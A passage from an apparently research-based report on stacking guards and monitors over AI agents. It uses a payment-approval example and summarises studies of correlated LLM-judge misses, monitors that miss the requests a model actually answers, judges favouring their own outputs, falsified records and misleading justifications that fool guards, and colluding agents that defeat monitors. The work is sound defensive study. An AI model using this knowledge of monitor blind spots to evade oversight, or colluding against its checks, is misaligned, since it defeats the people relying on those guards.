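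A third guard brings the joint miss rate down to 3.4%, and ten guards bring it to 0.28%. Almost everything that gets past the first two guards is a hard case, so each further guard removes only about 30% of what remains, whereas an independent guard would remove 89%. Under a veto, ten of these guards miss as little as 2.6 independent guards would, and that equivalent number keeps rising as more are added, whereas Kish's formula would count any number of them as at most 2.4 independent guards.

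Adding guards helps even less if no guard of a given type can catch certain cases. If 1% of harmful actions are unrecognisable to every LLM judge, the joint miss rate can't fall below 1%, however many judges are added. This may be what happened with Chen's 17 problems.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions built by different methods, which may find different cases hard. The joint miss rate is then the product of the two average miss rates plus the *covariance* of the two difficulties, which can be zero or negative. Suppose a second kind of guard also misses 70% of one bill in ten and 4% of the rest, but finds different bills hard. Both guards then miss the same bill only 0.7% of the time, which is less often than if their misses were independent. So on this model, a second guard that finds different bills hard is more useful than another of the same kind, even if it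 misses just as many.

### A rule layer and four judges

Yang tested this idea on guards for AI agents, using 1,119 proposed actions, mostly commands and code, each labelled "allow", "warn" or "block". Yang counted misses on the 560 actions labelled "block". The guards were a rule layer, which compared each action's text with 174 fixed patterns, and four LLM judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. In 50 of the 112 batches sent to Opus 5, the service answered with Opus 4.8 instead.

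A guard could also answer "review", which passes the action to a person. Yang therefore counted misses in two ways. The lenient count, used above for the pair of judges, treats "review" as a catch. The strict count treats it as a miss, because nothing has yet stopped the action. The table gives the strict count and the number of joint misses expected from multiplying the guards' individual miss rates.

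| Guards | Missed by all, of 560 | Predicted by multiplying | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 8 | 1.32 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 12 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 11 | 1.44 |
| All four judges | 19 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 11 | 1.86 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 8 | 1.88 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | 15 | 2.03 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 8 | 2.09 |

Any two judges together were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rule layer with one judge was worth 1.86 to 2.09. The rule layer with any single judge let through fewer harmful actions than all four judges together. Yet the rule layer alone missed 13.9% of harmful actions, a higher share than three of the four judges missed.

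Yang also tested each of the four possible trios of judges with one more guard, either the remaining judge or the rule layer, and counted the harmful actions that the trio missed and the added guard caught. The rule layer caught 17 to 28 of each trio's misses, compared with 0 to 13 for the remaining judge. Across the four trios, the counts add up to 86 for the rule layer and 22 for the remaining judge, but the trios overlap, so the 86 are not all different actions.

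A guard's own miss rate was a poor predictor of how much it would add to other guards. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but its score stayed at 86 because every trio of judges already caught the harmful actions that the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions when used alone but still scored 9.

### What counts as a catch

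The rule layer led the fourth judge by 86 to 22 under the strict count, but by only 31 to 21 under the lenient one. The lead shrank because GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Counting those answers as catches cut its miss rate from 9.8%, which was ordinary, to 1.4%, by far the lowest of any guard.

Counting "review" as a catch changed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in GPT-5.5's favour. GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges had all missed, but 8 of those catches were requests for review. Its misses also looked much less correlated with the other judges' than under the strict count, which treats "review" as a miss. Which count is right for a company depends on whether a person examines each escalated payment before it leaves or the payment goes out while the request sits in a queue.

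### How far the result extends

The rule layer did well partly because its developers had tuned it on 300 of the 1,119 actions and had added rules after seeing it fail on some of another 630. On both groups it missed about 6% of harmful actions. On the remaining 189, which came from areas the rules did not target, such as cloud identity, it missed 46 of the 87 harmful ones, or 53%. A guard with that miss rate would let through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two guards' misses were independent. On these 189 actions, a judge paired with the rules beat a pair of judges in only one of twelve comparisons under the strict count.

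Yang also tested 558 risky commands that another team had collected. The rule layer missed 431 of them, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. Pairs that included the rule layer were still less correlated than pairs of judges, but they were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

The pattern held when the models changed. When Yang repeated the main test with fixed model versions, including an older Sonnet, the Sonnet judge's misses fell from 95 to 21 under the lenient count, and its false alarms rose from 4 to 76 out of 379 harmless actions. Two judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers under the strict count, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. The correlation between two guards may therefore be more stable than either guard's own miss rate.

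Yang detected no correlation in the pairs that included the rule layer, but each pair had only 7 to 14 joint misses, too few to establish independence. The test was also limited because Yang had developed the rule layer and no adversary adapted to the guards. The results are averages over a fixed set of actions, and an attacker who looked for actions that both guards miss could do much more damage than one would expect from those averages.

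The 86 also doesn't count false alarms, which independence increases. Two guards that can each veto a payment hold up more harmless payments when they make different mistakes than when they make the same ones. On 246 harmless actions, the rule layer raised 17 false alarms, and each of the four judges raised at most one of the same alarms. Adding the rules to any of these judges would therefore have blocked at least 16 more harmless actions, or 6.5% of the total. Some of the 246 actions were deliberately difficult, so everyday work would probably produce fewer false alarms, but a company would need to check that before deciding the rule layer was worth adding.

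### Nine judges, and shared misconceptions

Kohli's panel shows how correlation affects a vote. It barely beat its best judge on one collection and lost to it on two others. The nine judges came from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of short passages in the first collection, they decided whether the second passage followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. This is text classification, with no agents or harmful actions, and the models included GPT-4o and others that are now old. But the correlation is easy to measure because every judge answered every question.

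The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By Kish's formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similarly correlated judges could not raise that number above 2.56. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96. On the other two collections, the nine were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48.

The judges tended to make errors on the same items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, though we would expect less than one item that all nine got wrong if their errors were independent. When all the judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, so a company that released payments whenever nine such judges agreed would be trusting their agreement far too much.

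Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, compared with the actual 72%. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers barely changed the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased it slightly. Human annotators were more independent than the judges, though not fully. Kohli estimated that ten of them were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

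It is unclear how much of this comes from hard cases. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and on the first collection it explained only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Yang measured difficulty by how many of the other guards missed an action, and attributed 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to it, depending on which guards were used to measure difficulty and how misses were counted. The gap may arise because the two studies analysed different tasks and quantities, but it would also make sense if language models and people find different things hard. If so, asking people which cases are difficult would be a poor way to predict where a panel of judges will fail together.

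Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found shared errors across a much larger set of models. They analyzed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

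*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions, where models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

These agreement figures don't translate directly into joint miss rates. A guard that has to approve or block a harmful payment can only be wrong by approving it, so two guards that both err always agree. The figures do show that models share misconceptions, which makes it less plausible that their errors are random noise that a vote could average out.

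The problem may grow as models improve. Even after accounting for shared developers and architectures, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that combining monitors helps less as the individual monitors get better.

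### Whether another vendor buys independence

Buying the second guard from a different company may reduce shared misses, since models from one developer often share training data and methods. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company were more likely to agree on their errors, by 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. Chen compared 15 models on a mixed set of questions and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. At equal quality, combining answers from different models with less correlated errors also worked better than combining repeated answers from a single model.

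Models from different families are only slightly less correlated than models from the same family. On Chen's harder questions, the correlation was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them. In Kohli's panel, it was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, fewer than the 2.09 for an average panel of seven.

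The study closest to guarding found no clear benefit from combining judges from different companies. Yang's pairs of one Claude judge and GPT-5.5 were worth slightly more than pairs of Claude judges, but the strict count removed about half of that difference. Nobody had recorded exactly how the GPT-5.5 verdicts were collected, either. Yang then added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, with complete records. Pairing it with each of the other four judges gave the equivalent of 1.26 to 1.34 independent layers, about the same as two Claude judges. Pairing it with the rule layer gave 1.83.

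Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, reached a similar result with 300 factual claims. In their system, some models proposed quotations as evidence and an auditor model checked them. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the verdicts correct more often or more independent of a separate judge's verdicts.

Gorbett and colleagues explain why lower correlation can matter so little. They used simple classifiers that read the internal activity of 15 models from five families to judge whether fixed claims were true. With one type of classifier, pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint errors depend on how accurate each model is as well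 as on the correlation.

For more accurate guards, the same change in correlation would reduce joint misses by a larger proportion. If two guards each miss 10.5% of harmful actions, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share that both miss from 4.5% to 3.5%, a cut of about a fifth. But that advantage disappears if the guard from the other vendor misses more than about 15%.

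A second vendor can also protect against problems these correlations don't measure, such as an outage or a model change like the one that affected Yang's Opus judge. But a difference in vendor is weak evidence that two guards will miss different actions. Across Gorbett and colleagues' combinations of models and datasets, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

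## Guards that share models or information with what they watch

Two guards that miss the same fraudulent bills are less useful than two that miss different ones. Similarly, a guard that misses the same bills as the payer can add almost nothing, even if it does well in tests. If the payer already refuses nine out of ten fraudulent bills, a guard that catches those nine but misses the tenth saves the company no money.

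A guard can run on the same model, read the same text, or rely on the same evidence as the agents it watches or other guards.

Suppose the payer and its guard run on the same model, which tends to treat suppliers with similar names as one company. The payer sends one supplier's money to another, and the guard misses the mistake, even though nobody has attacked the system and every document is accurate.

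Now suppose the guard and the payer run on different models, but the guard reads the payer's note explaining the payment. In the note, the payer wrongly states that the matcher has confirmed the bank account. If the guard accepts this, it may approve the payment without checking the account itself.

Finally, suppose the guard ignores the note and compares the payment with the invoice. If the invoice gives the wrong account number and the payer copies it, the guard will find that the two match. A better model wouldn't help, because the guard has nothing else to compare the payment with.

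### A shared model

In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argued that supervisors built on the same kind of model as the agents can inherit the agents' biases and fail along with them, but they offered no measurements. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed that a robot's guard should share no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible. They admitted that this is hard to ensure when the guard is itself a large pretrained model, because even models from different companies can share training data.

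Karne's study of safety monitors, which found little benefit from pairing them, suggests that the difficulty is serious. Karne mainly tested whether monitors catch the requests that a model would actually answer. He took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, prepared three differently worded versions of each, and sent every version eight times to the protected model, Google's Gemma-4-31B. In the wording it answered most often, the model complied at least once with 340 of the requests and refused the other 307 every time.

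Four of the seven monitors read the text of the request. The other three read Gemma's internal activity as it processed the request, and two of those were *probes*, small classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests from that activity. Each monitor had a threshold at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless requests.

| Monitor | What it reads | Caught, of the 307 refused | Caught, of the 340 answered |
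|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
| Latent Guard | Gemma's activity | 66% | 24% |
| Attention probe | Gemma's activity | 71% | 22% |
| Linear probe | Gemma's activity | 67% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |

Every monitor did better on requests that Gemma refused anyway than on the ones that mattered, which Gemma did not refuse. The difference was a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The attention probe caught 45% of all requests, but only 22% of those that Gemma did not refuse.

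The answered requests don't seem to have been simply the milder ones. When Karne split the requests into eight categories of harm, the four text monitors taken together still caught refused requests more often than answered ones in every category. Two automated graders also both found a harmful answer to 86% of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in the bluntest version and answered in another.

The cause seems to be that Gemma and the monitors respond to how a request is worded as well as what it asks for. To test this, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activity in the direction associated with a change of wording, without changing the text. The guard then flagged 100% of answered requests, up from 26%, whereas random changes of the same size had almost no effect. This was a single experiment on one guard. None of the four text monitors comes from Google, so the weakness can't come from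 sharing Gemma's parameters. It probably comes from similar training data.

If all the monitors share a weakness, that would also help explain why pairing them added so little at a combined false-alarm rate of 1%. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same request more often than independent monitors would have.

Retraining a single guard worked much better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings. The retrained guard caught 89% of a separate set of 105 requests that Gemma had answered, up from 24%, with the threshold still set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests. But it also wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless requests that contain violent-sounding words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4%. On this evidence, a company in the same position would do better to fix one guard's weakness than to add six more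 guards with the same weakness.

### Judges that favour answers like their own

A guard often has to decide whether an agent's work is right without knowing the right answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports a test of this situation in which nine LLM judges, using only their own knowledge, marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The models also answered a multiple-choice version, which the researchers used to measure each model's true accuracy and how far its mistakes overlapped with each judge's.

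Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on the multiple-choice questions the smaller Qwen was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. After the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* does not establish that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing the model's ability. Similarity could plausibly raise scores because a judge with no answer key will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

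A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, which can look like favouritism in such tests. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Who Judges Matters* by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. Across 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, each family received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for others would have made the strongest family look heavily biased and the weakest look fair.

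Much of this preference may come from familiarity. The judges found their own family's text more predictable, giving each word or part of a word about twice the probability on average, and accounting for that reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The order of the answers was a much bigger problem than this preference. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the winner changed in 55.4% of the comparisons.

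Newer models may favor their own work less. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent preference when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged descriptions written by several models, including their own. The GPT judge was harsher on GPT's descriptions than the Gemini judge was. But an impartial judge can still share the mistakes of the model it checks. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) therefore warns against treating agreement between a judge and a related model as independent verification. If the payer and its guard agree that a bill for "site support" falls under an order for "installation", their agreement may show only that both models read the phrase the same way.

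### Shared text

The text a guard reads can affect its verdict even if the model stays the same. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes and emails. The models rated each action either in a new conversation or in the one where they had just produced it. They tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier work.

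The effect was largest on bad work. In one test, a model rated correct code above faulty code about 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when it rated its code in the same reply that produced it. In another setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a compromised code change. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably help.

The bias came from the conversation, not from simply telling the model that it had written the code. A company that wants to use the payer's model as a guard should therefore start a new conversation containing only the proposed payment and the records needed to check it. It should also test the guard on payments that the payer itself proposes. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias often disappeared on work from other sources, so a standard set of test cases would make the guard look better than it is.

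Guards can also influence one another through text. In an experiment in *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a second model reviewed Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning and answers on exam questions that contained a misleading cue. With one kind of cue, Qwen alone was right 66.5% of the time and Kimi-K2.5 alone 82%. When Kimi read Qwen's reasoning first, it was right only 50% of the time, so adding the more accurate model as a reviewer gave worse answers than using either model alone.

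Other reviewers helped. GPT-4o raised accuracy on the same questions to 82.8%, although with a different kind of cue, Qwen did slightly worse with GPT-4o's review than alone. A company can't predict whether a model will review well from how well it answers alone, but it can have the two guards reach their verdicts separately, so that the first one's reasoning doesn't influence the second.

A guard with direct access to the facts can still be misled by false information in its instructions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed for themselves that all 200 rows had arrived, but the judge whose instructions included one false comment about the work still marked the work as a failure.

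### Shared evidence

An accounts department checks an invoice against records the sender doesn't control, such as the purchase order and the company's own list of suppliers. Zanolini found that published designs for AI monitors rarely apply this principle. They may use several models, but only one of the designs Zanolini reviewed gives each guard a different record to check.

Zanolini tested how this affects payment approval. In the experiments, a *source* is an independent record that a guard checks a payment against. The three sources were the invoice email, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's online portal. Each contained enough information to check the payee, account, amount and reference.

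There were twelve guards, one for each pairing of four small open models (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) with three sources. Each guard read its source, the original request, the proposed payment and the paying agent's written justification. The attacks tampered with a source, the justification or both. Some aimed to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others to get a genuine one blocked. An attack counted as fooling a guard if the guard gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments.

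After a pilot with 2,200 test cases, Zanolini set new predictions before testing them on 6,560 more. The attacks that got frauds approved all worked through a source, and they fooled only the guards that read it. In about 99.9% of 3,120 attempted frauds, all the guards that wrongly approved shared one source. When an attack targeted only the justification, every model's guards approved fewer than half of the frauds.

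Wrong refusals spread much further because every guard read the justification, so misleading text there could reach all twelve. In the largest groups, it led eight to ten guards, using different sources, to refuse genuine payments. Some models were much easier to fool than others. Of 38 such attacks, each aimed at one or two models, all 38 fooled Ministral, including those aimed at other models, while 17 fooled Qwen and 9 fooled Llama. When Zanolini hid the justification from the guards, no attack of this kind fooled any of them.

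Among Zanolini's guards, sharing a source predicted which ones would fail together far better than sharing a model did. Across all pairs, the rank correlation with failing together was 0.70 for having the same source and 0.01 for having the same model. This is compatible with the studies of LLM judges, because those judges had to rely on their own knowledge. Zanolini's guards could compare the payment with a record, so the record mattered more than what the model knew.

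### Counting sources instead of votes

Engineers of distributed computer systems can handle joint failures by listing the sets of components that may fail together, then choosing a rule that still works if any one of those sets fails. Zanolini applied this method to guards, with separate lists for guards that can wrongly approve together and guards that can wrongly block together.

Suppose the invoice company has nine guards, with models A, B and C each reading all three sources through separate guards. An attacker can falsify any one source, or mislead any two of the models through the justification. A fraud backed by a falsified invoice gets these verdicts:

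| | Invoice | Supplier record | Portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | approve | block | block |
| Model B | approve | block | block |
| Model C | approve | block | block |

A genuine payment whose justification misleads models A and B gets these:

| | Invoice | Supplier record | Portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | block | block | block |
| Model B | block | block | block |
| Model C | approve | approve | approve |

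Both payments have three approvals, so a rule that only counts approvals can't stop the fraud and let the genuine payment through. Giving some guards more weight doesn't help. Under any weighting, the guards reading at least one source hold a third or more of the total weight, and the guards running on at least one model hold a third or less. The attacker can therefore always find a fraud with at least as much support as some genuine payment. A rule that requires approvals from guards reading at least two different sources decides both cases correctly, because the fraud's approvals all come from guards reading one source, while the genuine payment's come from guards reading three.

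Such a rule exists only if, for every set of guards that can wrongly approve together and every set that can wrongly block together, at least one guard is outside both. Otherwise, the guards that still approve a genuine payment during a blocking attack could all be fooled into approving a fraud. The system would receive the same verdicts in both cases, so it would have to pay both or block both.

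On attacks that Zanolini had not used to tune the rules, the two-source rule blocked 0.9% of genuine payments, including payments under attack. The best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to guards with better records, blocked 7.4%. Both let through about 0.1% of frauds. Simpler votes blocked far more genuine payments, 33.2% with the best fixed number of approvals and 57.1% with a majority vote.

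The size of the two-source rule's advantage depends on how well the attacks used for tuning represent later ones. When Zanolini left all attacks written for one of the models out of the tuning and tested on those, the two-source rule still blocked fewer genuine payments, but in three of four cases the difference was below the five percentage points that Zanolini had set as the minimum worthwhile. Against an attacker who chose the most damaging of the study's 84 attack types for each rule, the two-source rule blocked 10% of genuine payments, the weighted vote 60%, and the majority vote all of them.

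### The worst case, and a guard without a language model

Zanolini had also predicted that the twelve guards would meet the condition for a rule that is both safe and usable, but they didn't. One attack made ten of the twelve block genuine payments. The other two, which ran on Qwen and Gemma, both read the invoice, so a falsified invoice could have made them approve a fraud. No rule based on the twelve guards' verdicts could therefore handle both attacks. The study plan had committed Zanolini to reporting this as a negative result, although on average the two-source rule did better than voting.

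A second planned test added a rule layer that compared the payment's fields with the supplier's entry in the accounting system. The rule layer didn't read the justification, so misleading text had no effect on it. Under the attack that had defeated the twelve, approvals now came from two sources, the invoice and the accounting system. The enlarged set met the condition against every attack in the study. The two-source rule blocked 0.6% of genuine payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote-counting rule.

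In an ordinary vote, the rule layer would have had one of thirteen votes, and the misled guards would have outvoted it. Under the two-source rule, approval from the rule layer and one invoice reader was enough to let genuine payments through. Yang measured a different advantage, in which a rule layer caught harmful actions that the LLM judges missed.

One rule layer doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. An attacker who falsified the accounting entry would make the layer block a genuine payment, and if the same attacker misled every language model, no guard would be left to approve it. To withstand both one falsified record and misleading text, the company would need three guards that text can't influence, each checking a different record, so that two would still approve if the third failed. Zanolini shows that withstanding *b* falsified records takes 2*b* + 1 such guards.

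Zanolini concedes that if all three sources were tables with the same fields, three rule layers would be enough for this task, without language models. But the invoice is an email and the portal is a web page, so something has to read them. Some actions, such as sending a message or agreeing to a contract clause, have no fields to compare.

The two-source rule also depends on the sources being independent. If the portal fills in its account numbers from the same database as the invoices, the portal and the invoices count as one source, and a database error will reach both. Zanolini used invented payments and suppliers, with sources designed to be independent. A real company would have to trace where each record comes from before it could rely on the figures.

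### When sharing a model is worth it

A guard that runs on the payer's own model may be better at interpreting what the payer does than a weaker guard on a different model, and this could outweigh the weaknesses it shares with the payer. To choose between them, a company needs to know how many of the payer's own mistakes each guard catches. Suppose the guard on the payer's model catches 90% of fraudulent bills in a general test, but only 60% of those the payer would actually pay. A weaker guard on another model that catches 70% of both groups would be the better choice. If it caught only 50% of both, the company should keep the guard on the payer's model.

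There is little evidence that a guard's closeness to the model it watches helps in itself. Karne's three internal monitors were as close as a guard can be, reading the protected model's activity directly. They caught 21% to 24% of the requests it answered, while the best two text monitors caught 47% and 55%. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), judges read accounts written by a small Qwen model. A judge running on that same model did no better than one running on DeepSeek, and usually did worse. DeepSeek's model is much more capable, which could explain the difference, but a large judge from the writer's own Qwen family also scored slightly lower than DeepSeek on every test.

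The evidence that capability helps is clearer. In the study of judges that favour similar models, the correlation between similarity and score, after accounting for accuracy, was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones. So a capable guard may lose less than a weak one from resembling the payer.

The best support for sharing a model comes from Zanolini's tests of larger models, which used 340 of the pilot's cases. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each ran three guards, with each guard reading a different source. No guard approved a fraud unless someone had falsified the record it was reading, and misleading text caused only one genuine payment to be blocked. When all three guards ran on Opus, or all three on Astra, requiring approvals from two sources stopped every fraud in the final test and blocked no genuine payments.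 Sharing a model did no harm there because the guards had separate evidence.

Mixing vendors would have added nothing in that test, because Opus, Astra and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro erred on exactly the same checks out of 1,020. However, checking against a second source revealed what readers of a falsified source had missed.

The model does have to be good at ignoring misleading text. When such text appeared in the justification, DeepSeek-V3.2 blocked 45% of the genuine payments. With three DeepSeek guards on three sources, even the best rule blocked 34.5% of genuine payments, because all three had read the same justification. DeepSeek is far larger than Qwen 3.5 9B but was about as easy to mislead, so size wasn't the explanation.

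Even the strongest models can have a weakness that their copies share. Opus blocked 30% of genuine payments when the invoice email looked as if someone had tampered with it, even though it had confirmed that every field matched. Three guards on Opus might well block a payment if two sources looked suspicious, though if only one did, the other two guards could still approve it. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek blocked none of the same payments, so a company with guards on more than one model would have had some protection against this problem, which Zanolini discovered only by accident.

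## What each guard can see: repeating a check or covering a new one

All of Zanolini's guards checked the same thing, whether a payment matched a record, though they looked it up in different places. A company can also add guards that check other things or watch different parts of the system. Adding guards can therefore mean repeating the same check or adding new ones, and the two can have very different effects.

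In the earlier example, a guard that looked up suppliers left the invoice team making 82 bad payments a month, 80 of them duplicates. Adding a second guard that does the same check would reduce the total to 80.2, if its misses were independent of the first guard's. If the second guard instead read the payment ledger and caught 90% of the duplicates, the total would fall to 10.

For guards that each have a veto, and whose misses are independent within each type of harm, the general formula is:

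overall miss rate = Σ *w*ₕ × (*m*₁ₕ × *m*₂ₕ × … × *m*ₙₕ)

Here *w*ₕ is the share of harmful actions that belong to type *h*, and *m*₁ₕ is the first guard's miss rate on that type. A guard that can't detect a type of harm has a miss rate of 1 on it. Adding copies of a guard shrinks the product of miss rates for the types it already catches well, but leaves the product at 1 for the types it can't detect. Wang and colleagues built twenty monitors for *TrinityGuard*, each looking for a different risk, to try to cover those undetected types.

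Some harms are hard to put on such a list because they come from an agent failing to act. Guard models usually look for actions that violate a safety requirement, and *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) argues that this leaves out the duties an agent fails to carry out. If the matcher finds signs that a supplier's bank details are forged and doesn't report them, there is no action to flag, so ten guards that check actions would miss the failure just as one would.

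### Harms that arise between agents

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They studied organisations that control all of their own agents, so the problem can arise without a hostile outsider.

One failure they describe is a cascade, in which agents pass on an error and reinforce it. Suppose the reader misreads a €1,950 bill as €19,500. The matcher finds that the bill doesn't match the order, treats the difference as a price rise and updates the supplier's price list. The payer pays the bill, and the team then checks all later bills from that supplier against the wrong price. A guard on the matcher would have seen a plausible update, and a guard on the payer would have seen a payment that matched the records.

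Other harms come from steps that are harmless on their own. One agent may add suppliers, another approve orders and a third pay bills. If all three act on the same forged email, the company pays a supplier that doesn't exist, even though each agent did only what its role allows. Dividing these jobs protects a company only if each agent checks the case for itself, and an agent that receives a one-line instruction from the previous agent has little to check.

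*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports that the way work is divided among agents can greatly affect how many harmful requests they complete. Working alone, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed 10% of a set of harmful requests in a web browser. When a planner passed the steps to two specialists, all running on the same model, the team completed 38%. Refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% of requests to between 40% and 45%. A team whose agents all exchanged messages directly, so that each could see the whole request, completed 7%.

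No arrangement was safest everywhere. A central coordinator gave the worst result in the browser (31%) but the best of three layouts on a coding benchmark (17.5%). The worst layout for coding was a pipeline in which each agent saw only the previous agent's output (42.5%). The choice of model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. In every arrangement, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the browser requests and none of the coding requests. These systems had no guards, so the results show the hazard but not how well a guard would deal with it.

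*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested four defences, and none worked against every threat. When one agent in a coding team was compromised, an LLM monitor and a guardian agent that checked individual actions cut the attack's success rate by 60 percentage points. The same defences gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded, even though the guardian agent also kept a history of earlier actions. The attacks followed fixed templates, so the 60-point reduction might well be smaller against an adversary who adapted to the guards.

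Even with a single agent, a guard that checks individual actions may barely change how a task ends. *OSGuard* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where an action's safety depended on the state of the machine. Without a guard, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. The strongest guard reduced unsafe completions only modestly and left safe completions unchanged, so the tasks it affected must have gone unfinished.

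### Splitting one guard into several agents

Early experiments with "multi-agent" guards mostly split one guard's work among several agents. Two from 2024 are still worth knowing, although their models are old and they protected single chatbots, which have no messages between agents to watch.

*AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) filtered a chatbot's answers before the user saw them. The filter worked out the intention behind an answer, inferred what the user had asked, and then judged whether the answer was harmful. One agent could do all of this, or two or three agents could share it. Only one agent gave the verdict, so even three agents worked as a single guard. The experiment changed the number of agents and how they divided the work at the same time, but the check stayed the same.

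With LLaMA-2-13b as the filter's model, one agent cut the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that succeed with the defence in place, from 55.74% to 9.44%, and three agents cut it to 7.95%. The first agent therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Across the nine models that Zeng and colleagues tried in the filter, going from one agent to three lowered the attack success rate for four and raised it for five. The five with higher rates all had fewer false alarms, and two of the four with lower rates had many more. In these seven cases, splitting the guard acted much like moving its threshold. The other two models improved on both measures.

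The researchers then added Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful text, as a fourth agent. This was a different kind of addition because it brought in a separately trained model. They tested it with LLaMA-2-7b, whose three-agent version blocked far too much:

| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.87% | 17.16% |
| Three agents | 3.13% | 37.32% |
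| Three agents and Llama Guard | 11.08% | 6.80% |

Four agents let through more than three times as many attacks as three did. The judging agent weighed Llama Guard's opinion along with the others, without giving it a veto, so a "safe" verdict from Llama Guard could lead the judge to approve an answer it would otherwise have blocked. Compared with one agent, four let through about as many attacks but raised well under half as many false alarms.

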